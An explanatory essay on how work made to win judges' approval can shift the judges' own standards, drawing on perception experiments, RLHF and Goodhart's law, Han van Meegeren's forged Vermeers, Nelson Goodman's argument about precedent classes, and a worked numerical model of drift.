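# How work made to please its judges can change the judges' standards

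## How a judge's standard is formed and how it can move

A curator decides whether a painting is by Vermeer, an archaeologist decides whether a chipped stone is a tool, and a chatbot's user decides which of two answers is better. Each is an evaluator, which is a person, committee or piece of software whose verdict decides what counts as good, correct or authentic. An evaluator's standard is whatever an item must have before the evaluator accepts it. Few evaluators work from a written rule alone. Most compare a new item with a reference set, which is the set of items they already accept. The curator's reference set is the undisputed Vermeers, and the archaeologist's is the tools from well-dated sites.

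People who make things for an evaluator usually know how their work will be judged, or find out by trial, and shape it accordingly. A forger studies what the experts look for. A company that trains a chatbot adjusts it until people like what it writes. Such work can win approval it does not deserve. A less familiar problem is that it may also shift the evaluator's standard without anyone deciding to change it. Once an evaluator accepts an item, it joins the reference set, and the evaluator compares later items with it, as happened with the fake Vermeers of the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren.

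### Fooling a judge and moving a standard

Suppose a shopper buys a bottle of extra virgin olive oil that the producer has secretly cut with cheap refined oil. The shopper tastes it, likes it and believes the label. The shopper is wrong about that one bottle, but if a friend serves a genuine, peppery oil the next day, the shopper will judge it just as they would have otherwise.

Now suppose the shopper keeps buying the cut oil for two years and comes to think good olive oil should taste that bland. The friend's uncut oil now seems harsh, perhaps even off, while other cut oils that the shopper might once have sent back taste right. The friend's oil is the same as before, and nobody has lied about it. Because the shopper's standard has changed, the shopper now misjudges even bottles that the dishonest producer never touched.

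A fooled evaluator misjudges one item but still judges everything else as well as before. To test whether a standard has moved, one therefore has to check verdicts on other items, preferably on an item that has not changed and that the evaluator has judged before. If the verdict on that item changes over time, there has been evaluator drift. The remedies also differ. Exposing the fraud corrects the fooled shopper at once, but the shopper in the second story can learn the whole truth about the old favourite and still wince at the pepper.

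### The parts of a standard

A standard has several parts, which can move separately. The reference set can gain or lose members. It becomes contaminated when false or unsuitable items are accepted as genuine, which is called reference contamination. Contamination doesn't always move the standard, since an expert can accept a fake and never think of it again. The threshold can also move, so that the evaluator looks for the same qualities but demands more or less of them. Finally, the criteria can change, either because the evaluator begins to care about something new or because the weights shift, so that smoothness, for example, counts for more and pepper for less.

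A stricter threshold and a new set of weights can look much the same from the outside, because either can make items fail that used to pass. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, designed a study to tell them apart. They had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, usually some weeks apart, on eight dimensions such as originality and clarity, and then overall. One idea was the same in both rounds, so any change in its score was a change in leniency. An item kept fixed for this purpose is called an anchor. To detect a change in weights, they regressed the overall score on the eight dimension scores and checked whether the coefficients differed between the rounds.

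A change in the threshold also affects some kinds of verdict more than others. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. A voter sees two answers, perceives their quality as *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub>, and holds a threshold *r*. If even the better answer falls short, so that max(*q*<sub>a</sub>, *q*<sub>b</sub>) < *r*, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the better one. A rise in *r* means more rejections, but *r* plays no part in the choice between the two answers. An absolute verdict, such as "acceptable" or "7 out of 10", therefore depends on a standard the evaluator carries in memory, while a relative verdict compares two items that are both in front of the evaluator. The model is consistent with the paper's finding that verdicts on the public voting site Chatbot Arena became harsher for AI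 models that had not changed.

A voter who has learned to spot more flaws will perceive a lower *q* even if *r* hasn't changed, and the votes will look the same as if *r* had risen. Chen and colleagues accept this and count both as a rising standard. A change in the threshold doesn't affect relative verdicts, but a change in the weights on the criteria can, because it can reverse the order of *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub>.

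### Three accounts from psychology

Psychologists have long studied how the things a person has just judged affect their judgment of the next one, mostly using weights, patches of colour and small sums of money. The oldest of three influential accounts is Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory. Helson proposed that people combine their past experiences of a kind of thing into a reference point and judge each new example against it, so a suitcase feels light to someone who has spent the morning moving pianos.

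The usual experiment adds an extra weight to the ones people are judging. In *Minimally Effective Interpolated Stimuli in Weight Discrimination*, Bell and Baggett (1970) placed bottles of 100 to 300 grams on the palms of 24 American soldiers, who rated them on a scale from "very very light" to "very very heavy". In some rounds the series also included a piece of cardboard that weighed either 5 grams or half a gram. Either piece shifted the ratings of the bottles. Helson's own 1947 experiment had produced a shift with 5 grams but none with half a gram, so even slighter experiences than Helson had found seem to affect the reference point. Bell and Baggett also describe a 1933 experiment in which an extra weight of 15 grams led people to call more of the weights around 100 grams heavy, which means that the extra weight shifted judgments of the others away from itself.

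An example can shift later judgements towards it or away from it. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, Sherif, Taub and Hovland had six students rate weights of 55 to 141 grams from 1 to 6. In later sessions, the students lifted a reference weight before each one and were told to call the reference a 6. When the reference weighed 141 grams, the same as the heaviest in the series, their ratings moved up, towards it. When it was much heavier, up to 347 grams, their ratings moved down. The fall is unsurprising, since anyone who calls 347 grams a 6 must call 141 grams something less. The rise is more relevant to forgery, because the students accepted an example and its label on authority and then rated similar weights closer to that label. Six students lifting weights are thin evidence for any claim about paintings, but it is possible that judges shift their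 later verdicts towards a slightly wrong example and away from a grossly wrong one.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory has no single reference point. What matters is where an item stands in the whole collection that the judge has in mind. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the judgment of an item as

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

where *R* is the proportion of the range that lies below the item, *F* is the proportion of the other items that lie below it, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Take an item halfway up the range, with half of twenty items below it. Then *R* and *F* are both 0.5, and so is *J*, which comes to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Now add twenty better items, none of them better than the best so far. *R* stays at 0.5, but *F* drops to 0.25. With *w* at 0.5 the rating falls to 3.25, although the item is exactly what it was.

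Parducci tested the theory with a card game. Players turned over cards to win small sums and rated how satisfying each win was, from 1 to 7. In one condition the sums ran from 1 to 21 cents and most were near the top of that range; in the other they ran from 7 to 27 cents and most were near the bottom. The average win was 14 cents in both. Mean satisfaction was 4.5 in the first condition and 3.4 in the second, close to the 4.5 and 3.5 the theory predicted. Parducci also calculated the effect of raising half of the 21-cent wins in the first condition to 30 cents. The players would earn more, but by the formula their mean satisfaction should fall to 4.0, because 21 cents would no longer be the best win and would lie only about two thirds of the way up the range. If this carries over to other kinds of judging, a standard can move when one outstanding new item stretches the range of the reference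 set, or when many fairly good ones change the ranks within it.

The third account concerns judges who are looking for something. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, each for half a second, in colours from very purple to very blue. The students had to say whether each dot was blue. For about half of them, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout. For the rest, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% from dot 351 onwards. The first group judged a given colour the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group began to call colours blue that they had earlier called not blue, mostly those from the middle of the spectrum.

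The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common. In another run, they asked some students to be consistent, and gave others the same instruction plus the promise of a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted, though the bonus seems to have helped. The coefficient measuring the difference from the stable condition was 22.0 with no special instruction, 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus, and, oddly, 27.8 with the instruction alone. When the experimenters made blue dots more common, from 6% to 50%, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. The original effect also appeared with more complex material. As clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

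Such a shift is sometimes appropriate. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce. But a radiologist who starts to see tumours because tumours are scarce has made a mistake. The shift is appropriate only when the concept should depend on what else is around, and authenticity plainly should not.

This third account may overlap with Parducci's. When most dots are purple, a middling dot is bluer than more of the others, so its rank rises and it should look bluer. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the shift, and range-frequency theory could predict its size and how it developed over time.

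Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In older studies of search tasks, such as looking for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and each participant did the task twice, once being told after each answer whether it was right and once without feedback. As blue dots became rarer, people became readier to say "blue" without feedback, as in the 2018 study, and less ready with it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so their threshold for saying "blue" must have moved. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only how often they are saying no and compensate with extra yeses, whereas people with feedback see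 their false alarms accumulate and become more reluctant to say yes.

This matters in any trade where people learn of their mistakes late. A museum that hangs a fake gets no immediate signal that it has made an error. A dealer who looks through hundreds of canvases for one by a rare master is much closer to the participants who got no feedback than to those who did. If the results with dots carry over to paintings, the dealer will become more willing to accept a canvas as the master's work as the search goes on.

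### When approval becomes a training target

Developers can also train a machine to win favorable verdicts, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developers of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, have people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. They then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score *s*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>a</sub> − *s*<sub>b</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. During those rounds the reward model replaces the raters, and it reflects the standard they held when they made their comparisons. Because only differences between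 scores count, the comparisons don't show whether a rater has grown stricter about everything, but they do show a shift in the rater's criteria. However, the human feedback used in training mixes relative with absolute judgments, as Chen and colleagues point out, and the absolute ones can change when a rater's threshold moves.

The standard worry about this kind of training is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its familiar form, which Zhang and colleagues quote in passing, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school whose funding depends on exam results will teach to the exam, and the results eventually become a poor measure of what the pupils know. The exam and the way examiners mark it stay the same while pupils learn to exploit it.

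RLHF fits that picture as long as developers leave the reward model unchanged. But people keep reading what chatbots write, and developers return to people for the next round of comparisons. Text made to please earlier judges can therefore shape the standard used to judge later text. Goodhart's law in its usual form doesn't cover that case. Nor do systems account for it when they treat one round of human ratings as a permanent gold standard, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues criticise in AI tools for generating research ideas.

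When people select work because it wins approval, and that work then becomes an example, does the judges' standard move towards it, away from it, or not at all? The question applies both to a forger's picture in a museum and to a chatbot's answer in a set of model answers.

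## Van Meegeren's false Vermeers

The Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer (1632–1675) left few pictures, and in the early twentieth century nobody knew the exact number. In *Victims of Vermeermania* (2008), an essay in The New York Review of Books, James Fenton puts the number known today at thirty-something and notes that old documents mention at most ten more. The French critic Théophile Thoré had brought much of the work together only in the 1860s, when many of the pictures were still attributed to other painters. Two more turned up in 1911 and 1925, according to *Han van Meegeren* (2009), on the blog Alberti's Window, so experts in the 1930s had some reason to expect others.

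Their reference set of Vermeers was already unreliable. In 1935 Dirk Hannema, the director of the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam, organised the first Vermeer exhibition, which included fifteen paintings attributed to Vermeer. Six were not authentic, according to the reference website Essential Vermeer, and Fenton thinks only about half were genuine. In 1939 the art historian Ary Bob de Vries published a catalogue of 43 Vermeers, but in 1948 he accepted only 35.

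The set was thinnest in religious subjects. It included the early *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*, which Fenton says doesn't look like a Vermeer, and the *Allegory of Faith*, a baroque and plainly Catholic picture. In *The Van Meegeren affair* (1950), his review of a technical study of the forgeries, John Richardson recalls two scholarly theories about what else Vermeer might have painted. One was that Vermeer had travelled to Italy and been influenced by Caravaggio. The other was that he had painted a series of pictures for the meeting place of a secret religious society. Abraham Bredius, the most respected authority on Vermeer, believed in the Italian influence.

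### Two false Vermeers of the 1920s

At this time forgers were already selling Vermeers of a more familiar kind. *The Smiling Girl* and *The Lacemaker* both date from about 1925. Duveen Brothers, the leading dealers in old masters, sold the first to the American banker Andrew Mellon in December 1926, according to the National Gallery of Art's record of the painting, and the second in November 1927. The German connoisseur Wilhelm von Bode had vouched for both. In *Dutch Master*, a New Yorker review of two books on the case, Peter Schjeldahl points out that *The Smiling Girl* echoes a detail of a genuine Vermeer that Bode had loved since youth, so the forger seems to have had Bode in mind.

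Other experts followed Bode. In 1927 Seymour de Ricci welcomed *The Lacemaker* in a French journal article whose title means "The forty-first Vermeer". Cornelis Hofstede de Groot, who had compiled the standard catalogue of Dutch painters, included both *The Lacemaker* and *The Smiling Girl* in a 1929 book on Vermeer, and the Royal Academy in London hung *The Smiling Girl* as a Vermeer the same year. In 1937 Mellon's trust gave both pictures to the new National Gallery of Art in Washington.

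Bredius saw *The Supper at Emmaus* that same year. The painting looks nothing like the two girls, so they can hardly have been its precedents. If they helped it at all, it was probably by keeping up the expectation that lost Vermeers would surface.

### A picture made to confirm a theory

Han van Meegeren (1889–1947) was a Dutch portrait painter with conservative tastes and expensive habits. In 1935 and 1936, while living on the French Riviera, he painted four trial forgeries and sold none of them. Two were interiors in Vermeer's usual manner. Essential Vermeer points out that anyone could compare such pictures with the real ones in museums. For his next attempt, he chose a biblical subject from a supposed early phase of Vermeer's career, where there was very little to compare it with.

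*Emmaus* shows the risen Christ breaking bread with his disciples as they recognise him. Van Meegeren borrowed the composition from Caravaggio's 1606 version, so that a scholar who believed Vermeer had been influenced by Italian painting would see the picture as proof. The painting's obscure origin would also make sense if Vermeer had made it for one of Delft's clandestine Catholic churches. For anyone who examined the details, van Meegeren added a signature and put *pointillés*, small dots of paint, on the bread.

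The paint also had to pass physical tests. According to the Winterthur museum's *Han van Meegeren*, examiners of the period rubbed the surface with alcohol, which picks up fresh oil paint, and tried to push a heated needle into it. Oil paint takes decades to harden, so a new picture in oils would fail. The makers of the 1920s fakes had used gelatin glue, which resists alcohol but softens in water. Van Meegeren mixed his pigments with Bakelite, an early plastic, and baked the canvas until the paint hardened.

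Van Meegeren bought a seventeenth-century painting and scraped most of it away, keeping the old network of cracks. According to Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, he crushed his own lapis lazuli for the blue and used badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle would stick in the paint. To age the surface, he rolled the canvas around a cylinder and filled the resulting cracks with ink, which looked like dirt.

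Van Meegeren still had no provenance, or documented history, for the picture, so he made up a story about a Dutch family in Italy who needed money to escape Fascist persecution. Gerard Boon, a Dutch politician and fierce critic of Nazi Germany, believed the story and helped bring the picture to market.

In *The Burlington Magazine* in November 1937, Bredius wrote that he was inclined to call *Emmaus* Vermeer's masterpiece. He praised its religious sentiment above all, and said he needed neither the signature nor the dots on the bread to convince him. He found the picture "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". Bredius had been looking for a Vermeer of an unknown kind, and he took the difference as part of the discovery, although a judge who compares new items with a reference set would normally count it against the picture.

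Bredius could have compared *Emmaus* with the *Allegory of Faith*, which he had discovered and owned, and which Hannema had hung in his museum. Fenton is amazed that ten years after that painting left the country, both men had forgotten what Vermeer's religious art looked like. This lapse matters to any account of how forgeries change a standard, because the experts were already ignoring a painting they could have judged *Emmaus* against before *Emmaus* had influenced anyone.

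At least one judge, Edward Fowles, recognized *Emmaus* as a forgery. He inspected it in Paris for Duveen Brothers and cabled "PICTURE A ROTTEN FAKE". His employer, Joseph Duveen, kept the opinion private, so it did not stop the picture's acceptance, and Richardson notes that no expert disagreed with Bredius in print. The Rembrandt Society, the shipowner Willem van der Vorm, Bredius and other donors paid for the picture, which entered the Boymans in 1938 and soon became the museum's main attraction.

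### The fakes that followed

The table's dates and prices for *Emmaus* and the later fakes Van Meegeren sold come from Essential Vermeer. The two interiors imitate Pieter de Hooch, another Delft painter, and the rest are fake Vermeers.

| Picture | Painted | Buyer | Price in guilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Supper at Emmaus* | 1936–37 | Boymans Museum | 520,000–550,000 |
| *Interior with Drinkers* | 1937–38 | D. G. van Beuningen | 219,000–220,000 |
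| *Interior with Cardplayers* | 1938–39 | W. van der Vorm | 219,000–220,000 |
| *The Head of Christ* | 1940–41 | D. G. van Beuningen | 400,000–475,000 |
| *The Last Supper II* | 1940–42 | D. G. van Beuningen | 1,600,000 |
| *The Blessing of Jacob* | 1941–42 | W. van der Vorm | 1,270,000 |
| *Christ with the Adulteress* | 1941–42 | Hermann Göring | 1,650,000 |
| *The Washing of the Feet* | 1941–43 | Netherlands state | 1,250,000–1,300,000 |

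Göring, the second most powerful man in Nazi Germany, paid with 137 paintings according to Schjeldahl, or about two hundred according to Essential Vermeer. The rising prices suggest that buyers had grown more confident, but wartime prices are a poor guide to confidence. *The Last Supper* cost about three times as much as *Emmaus* in guilders but only about twice as much in dollars.

An accepted fake could make the next one easier to sell. Van Meegeren sold Van Beuningen the *Head of Christ* and then "found" the *Last Supper* for which the head was supposedly a study. Van Beuningen believed he already owned Vermeer's sketch and was eager to have the finished work.

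Fenton writes that the attribution of all the new biblical Vermeers rested entirely on the authenticity of *Emmaus*. In Schjeldahl's view, Van Meegeren no longer had to evoke Vermeer, because a new picture only had to be plainly by the painter of *Emmaus*. A genuine Vermeer would have failed that test, but Van Meegeren could hardly fail it because he had painted *Emmaus* himself. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Sherri Irvin later built arguments on this kind of dependence.

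If experts were comparing the new pictures with *Emmaus*, we would expect Van Meegeren to get away with worse work, and most writers think he did. He admitted that none of the later fakes came near the quality of the first. Richardson calls them "blatant horrors", and Schjeldahl finds the figures in Göring's picture badly drawn. But a 1967 Time-Life book, quoted by Essential Vermeer, admires the *Last Supper* as an accomplished composition of thirteen figures, painted largely from imagination because models might have talked.

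All of these critics knew the paintings were forgeries, which makes faults easier to find. The evidence from the paint depends less on hindsight. Investigators found traces of cobalt blue, a pigment that didn't exist in Vermeer's day. Bernard Keisch attributes this to carelessness in *The Mysterious Box* (1970), a booklet on nuclear science and art. However, the cobalt blue was mixed into Van Meegeren's ultramarine, as Wei-lun Toh reports in *Chemistry World*, and a supplier may have adulterated the ultramarine.

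I would expect a moved standard to produce this pattern, but so would other things.

Nobody asked the same expert to judge the same doubtful picture in both 1936 and 1942, so we have no direct comparison to show whether standards changed. The buyers of 1942 were also working under an occupation, which affected their judgment in ways unrelated to *Emmaus*.

### Confession and investigation

After the liberation, investigators traced Göring's "Vermeer" to Van Meegeren, and Dutch officers arrested him on 29 May 1945 for collaboration. He confessed to forgery after two weeks in custody according to Essential Vermeer, or six according to Richardson. *The Van Meegeren Art Forgeries*, a chapter in a mathematics textbook, dates the confession to 12 July, which fits Richardson's account. Van Meegeren said he had painted Göring's picture, five other Vermeers and two De Hoochs.

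Hardly anyone believed him. Selling a national treasure to the enemy could carry the death penalty, so he had a reason to lie. Under guard, he painted one more biblical "Vermeer", *Jesus among the Doctors*, to demonstrate his method. A sketch he made in custody is better evidence. On it he marked where an X-ray of *Emmaus* would reveal a small head from the painting underneath, and the head appeared there, according to the website *Fakes after Han van Meegeren*. Only someone who had seen the old canvas before *Emmaus* covered it could have known where the head was.

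The Belgian chemist Paul Coremans led the official investigation. His committee compared the cracks on the surface of the paintings with those in X-ray images, as the Dutch art-history institute RKD explains in *Counting Vermeer*. The two patterns match in a genuine old master, but these pictures had many surface cracks that did not appear in the X-rays. The chemists also found that the paint contained a phenol-formaldehyde resin, which belongs to the same family of plastics as Bakelite. The resin had enabled the pictures to pass the alcohol test, but its presence showed that they were forgeries.

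The trial opened in Amsterdam on 29 October 1947, with the forgeries hanging in the courtroom. The court sentenced Van Meegeren to a year in prison for forgery, and he died of heart failure in December.

Hannema and a few others refused to accept the result and went on campaigning for the pictures long after van Meegeren had confessed to forging them. According to Toh, the sceptics were former buyers and art historians with reputations at stake. That gave them other reasons to hold out, so their refusal doesn't show that *Emmaus* had changed their standard for judging a Vermeer.

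### What the lead showed

The argument over the paintings' age lasted until the 1960s, when a test based on radioactivity became available. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) described it in *Science*. The test relies on white lead, a pigment that artists have used for centuries. Lead ore contains traces of uranium, which decays through a long series of elements. The test depends on two members of this series: radium-226, with a half-life of about 1,600 years, and its descendant lead-210, a radioactive form of lead with a half-life of 22 years.

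In the ore, decaying radium replaces the lead-210 as fast as it disappears. Smelting breaks this balance, because most of the radium goes into the waste while the lead-210 stays with the ordinary lead. With its supply largely cut off, the lead-210 dwindles until it matches the little radium that remains. If *P* is the activity of lead-210 in a sample and *R* that of radium, then *t* years after smelting

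*P*<sub>t</sub> − *R* = (*P*<sub>0</sub> − *R*)e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

where λ is the decay constant of lead-210, about 0.0315 a year. In old paint *P* and *R* are equal, and in recent paint *P* is higher.

The equation can't give an exact date, because the starting value *P*<sub>0</sub> varies widely between batches of lead, but it can rule dates out. Keisch and colleagues take a hypothetical painting with a *P* of 2.0 and an *R* of 0.1, in disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. If its paint were 300 years old, the excess of *P* over *R*, now 1.9, would have halved between thirteen and fourteen times, so *P*<sub>0</sub> would have been about 24,000. But the highest starting values in their samples were between 100 and 200. In all ten of their samples of artists' white lead from the eighteenth century or earlier, *P* and *R* agreed to within roughly the measurement error.

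Scientists then applied the test to several pictures thought to be Van Meegeren's, including *Emmaus*. Keisch reports that none of the paint could have been more than 30 or 40 years old. This rules out Vermeer but doesn't prove who painted the pictures, and Keisch says only that Van Meegeren was "probably" telling the truth. The test's great merit here is that it doesn't compare a picture with other Vermeers, so no number of accepted fakes could have changed its result.

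Some newer tests lack that independence. Geochemists at VU Amsterdam have measured lead isotope ratios, which indicate where the lead came from, in eight undisputed Vermeers. These ratios can help expose a forgery, but a comparison with known Vermeers is only as reliable as the choice of those eight paintings.

### What the clean-up missed and what it swept away

Van Meegeren confessed only to pictures that the authorities already knew about, all of them made after 1936, his biographer Jonathan Lopez says in an interview about *The Man Who Made Vermeers*. The two pictures of girls in Washington therefore kept their attribution to Vermeer, which still appeared in the National Gallery's catalogues in 1968. According to Fenton, the gallery changed the attribution to "Follower of Jan Vermeer" in 1973 and to "Imitator" in 1978, and removed the pictures from its permanent collection in 1982. They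 had passed as Vermeers for more than 45 years after Mellon bought them, compared with eight years for *Emmaus*.

Who painted them is still uncertain. Arthur Wheelock, a curator at the gallery, argued in 1995 that they came from the workshop of Theo van Wijngaarden, a restorer and dealer in The Hague. Lopez attributes them to Van Meegeren, who worked with Van Wijngaarden in the 1920s. Van Wijngaarden's granddaughter told Lopez that her grandfather lacked the skill, and Lopez finds close similarities with the society portraits that Van Meegeren was painting under his own name. In a 2009 exchange of letters with Fenton, Lopez said that Wheelock had come to find this argument compelling, while Fenton preferred to keep an open mind. The gallery lists the painter only as an "Imitator of Johannes Vermeer". It showed both pictures again in 2022, in an exhibition that presented them as forgeries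 (The Art Newspaper, 2022).

Elsewhere the scandal made experts stricter. De Vries cut his catalogue from 43 Vermeers in the 1939 edition to 35 in 1948. He explained that the affair had opened his eyes and that he now felt bound to remove every doubtful work. Of the "Vermeers" in Van Meegeren's confession, only *Emmaus* had come to light by 1939, so most of the eight deletions must have been other pictures, which De Vries was now judging by a stricter standard.

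A higher threshold can also exclude genuine work. In 2001 the Metropolitan Museum in New York showed a small painting of a young woman seated at a virginal, a keyboard instrument, which the public had not seen for half a century. Larry Silver, reviewing Lopez's book for *caa.reviews*, says that the memory of the false Vermeers increased doubts about the painting. A 2004 sale catalogue reported that its canvas came from the same bolt of cloth as the undisputed *Lacemaker* in the Louvre. This is strong evidence that it came from Vermeer's studio, though one scholar attributes it to one of his daughters.

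### Why the fakes looked right

People who see *Emmaus* today tend to wonder how anyone could have taken it for a Vermeer. Lopez argues that a fake succeeds more through "its power to sway the contemporary mind" than through its fidelity to the past. Forgers unavoidably paint with the taste of their time. Viewers who share that taste don't notice it as modern, and may even admire the old master for having anticipated their concerns. The fake *Lacemaker* has the face of a 1920s party girl. The biblical pictures, Lopez argues, resemble the soulful art of the common people that the Nazis promoted. That style was everywhere in occupied Europe and vanished after the war, which would explain why the pictures look so strange now.

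The argument works better for the wartime fakes than for *Emmaus*. Bredius was living in Monaco when he judged the picture in 1937, before the occupation, although related styles were already common in Germany. Fowles saw it the same year and wasn't fooled. Silver finds the Nazi explanation "a little too pat" and gives at least as much weight to Bredius's search for early works with Catholic and Caravaggesque features. Richardson also cites the appeal of a pet theory, and Bredius's reputation, which discouraged dissent.

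National feeling probably helped too. In 1937 Dutch experts were under pressure to keep a supposed national treasure from going abroad. Edward Dolnick, in a passage quoted on the blog The Forger Strikes Back, writes that during the war the prospect of losing masterpieces to the Germans led Dutch industrialists to fling money at the sellers. Secrecy and haste also helped the forger. Comparison was difficult because the Dutch museums had moved their treasures into storage, and *Emmaus* itself went into limestone caves near Maastricht after only a couple of years on view.

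These explanations are hard to separate because the occupation ended, the museums recovered their pictures and Van Meegeren confessed, all within a few months. By 1950, when Richardson wrote that the figures "could not have been painted earlier than 1860", he already knew who had painted them.

The Washington pair offers a partial check, since nobody confessed to those pictures and Washington was never occupied. The art historian Max Friedländer held that a forgery takes about forty years to look dated. The two paintings of girls lost their attribution to Vermeer a little under fifty years after they were painted, which fits his rule fairly well and supports Lopez. But the National Gallery was also sponsoring Keisch's work on dating paint in those years, and laboratory methods may have done as much as changing taste to discredit the pictures.

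## Why one accepted fake makes the next easier to accept

Richardson could explain why the experts had fallen for *Emmaus*, but in the same review (reprinted from the New Statesman archive in 2021) he called their acceptance of the later and much worse pictures "more of a mystery". The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed an explanation in *Languages of Art* (1968). It is an aside of about a paragraph, but it depends on the argument that leads up to it.

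### Learning from labelled examples

Goodman begins with a different puzzle, in which Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hangs beside a superb copy. Documents and laboratory tests have settled which is the original, but a viewer can't see any difference between them. Goodman asks whether it matters to the viewer's experience which one Rembrandt painted. Many people would say no, because a difference that nobody can see can't be an aesthetic one.

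Goodman argues that the labels on the two *Lucretias* matter even while the pictures look alike, because what people can see depends on practice. Twins may look identical to everyone outside their circle, and people learn to tell Joe from Jim by looking at them while someone says which is which. Two pictures that look the same to a museum's messenger may look very different to him by the time he has become its director. The labels give viewers evidence that there may be a difference to find, make looking at the pictures now a form of training, and suggest what to compare.

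To recognise a Rembrandt by eye, a person must learn which features Rembrandts tend to have and other paintings tend to lack. What the person learns depends on the available examples and how others have labelled them. An X-ray that settles who painted one canvas therefore helps people judge other canvases that nobody has X-rayed.

Even correctly labelled examples can be generalised in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that Goodman had argued this in an earlier book, using the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds found after that date. Goodman thought people predict green only because they are used to applying the word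 "green". He doesn't connect the emeralds with Vermeer, but the paintings accepted as Vermeers by 1936 also fitted more than one description. They could be the work of a man who painted quiet interiors and had tried a biblical subject once, or of a man whose religious pictures had mostly gone missing. Each biblical picture that the experts then accepted was another example that fitted the second description.

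Goodman then turns to Van Meegeren's forgeries. In 1937, an expert had to decide whether a single unfamiliar picture was enough like the known Vermeers to be by the same painter. Once experts accepted the picture, they counted it among the known Vermeers. Goodman argues that each Van Meegeren added to that group changed the criterion for accepting the next, until experts were bound to mistake more Van Meegerens for Vermeers.

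Goodman thinks this also explains why a moderately trained layperson can now see what the best experts missed. People have better information, he argues, and he doesn't believe the public's eye has improved so much in twenty years. The fakes have been removed from the class of Vermeers and now form a class of their own. *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) quotes the English text: "a precedent-class for Van Meegeren has been established". With two labelled groups to compare, the differences are obvious. A few labelled Van Meegerens would have saved the experts of the 1930s from their mistake. Goodman adds that the layperson who spots a Van Meegeren so easily may still take a much weaker painter's work for a Vermeer.

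The Dutch art historian Maurits van Dantzig published such a comparison in 1947. *Das System Han van Meegerens* (Keazor, 2014) describes how he set details of *Emmaus* beside details from Vermeer, and then beside details from Van Meegeren's own paintings. Van Dantzig said that he had recognised the fake in 1939 and that the war had delayed his book. Keazor finds the comparisons illuminating, but points out that they became possible and convincing largely because Van Meegeren had confessed.

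Philosophers have objected to Goodman's argument mainly because he calls the difference between original and copy an aesthetic one. Allesøe thinks Goodman's criteria suit an archivist, who wants to know who painted what, but leave out the work's value. According to the encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in*, Goodman confuses an aesthetic difference with one that is merely relevant to aesthetics. Neither objection affects his point about precedents, which concerns attribution, so it still applies to an archivist with false Vermeers in the files.

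### A worked example

Goodman doesn't say how far each fake moves the criterion. An example with invented numbers shows what that depends on. Suppose that style varies along a single scale and every genuine work sits at 0. A judge accepts any picture within 1 of the average of the works accepted so far, so the limit is 1 at first. A forger who knows the limit paints ten fakes, one after another, each exactly at the current limit.

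If there is only one genuine work, the first fake sits at 1. The average becomes (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the limit rises to 1.5. The second fake sits at 1.5, which makes the average (0 + 1 + 1.5)/3 ≈ 0.83 and the limit 1.83. Every fake is 1 above the average at the time, so in a set that started with *n* genuine works, the *k*th fake raises the average by 1/(*n* + *k*). After ten fakes the limit is

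1 + 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + 10)

which comes to about 3.02 for one genuine work. For 35, the number of Vermeers that De Vries accepted in 1948, it comes to about 1.25.

Now suppose the judge ignores the average and accepts anything within 1 of *any* accepted work. The first fake can be at 1, the second at 2 and the tenth at 10, so the limit ends at 11, however many genuine works there were. If the judge instead compares each picture only with the genuine works, the forger can still get ten fakes accepted, but none of them can be beyond 1.

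| What the judge compares a picture with | Genuine works | Limit after ten fakes | Would a new work at 0 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of accepted works | 35 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Average of accepted works | 1 | 3.02 | No |
| Closest accepted work | 1 or 35 | 11 | Yes |
| Genuine works only | 1 or 35 | 1 | Yes |

If the judge compares new works with the average of those already accepted, fakes shift the standard faster when there are few genuine works. Moving the limit from 1 to past 2 takes about sixty fakes when there are 35 genuine works, but only three when there is one. In that case, the third fake also raises the average to 1.08, so the judge would then reject a newly discovered work at 0, although it is exactly like the only genuine one. Schjeldahl described the same situation when he remarked that a real Vermeer would have failed the test of likeness to *Emmaus*. A judge who instead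 compares new works with the closest accepted one would accept real Vermeers, but also everything else from −1 to 11.

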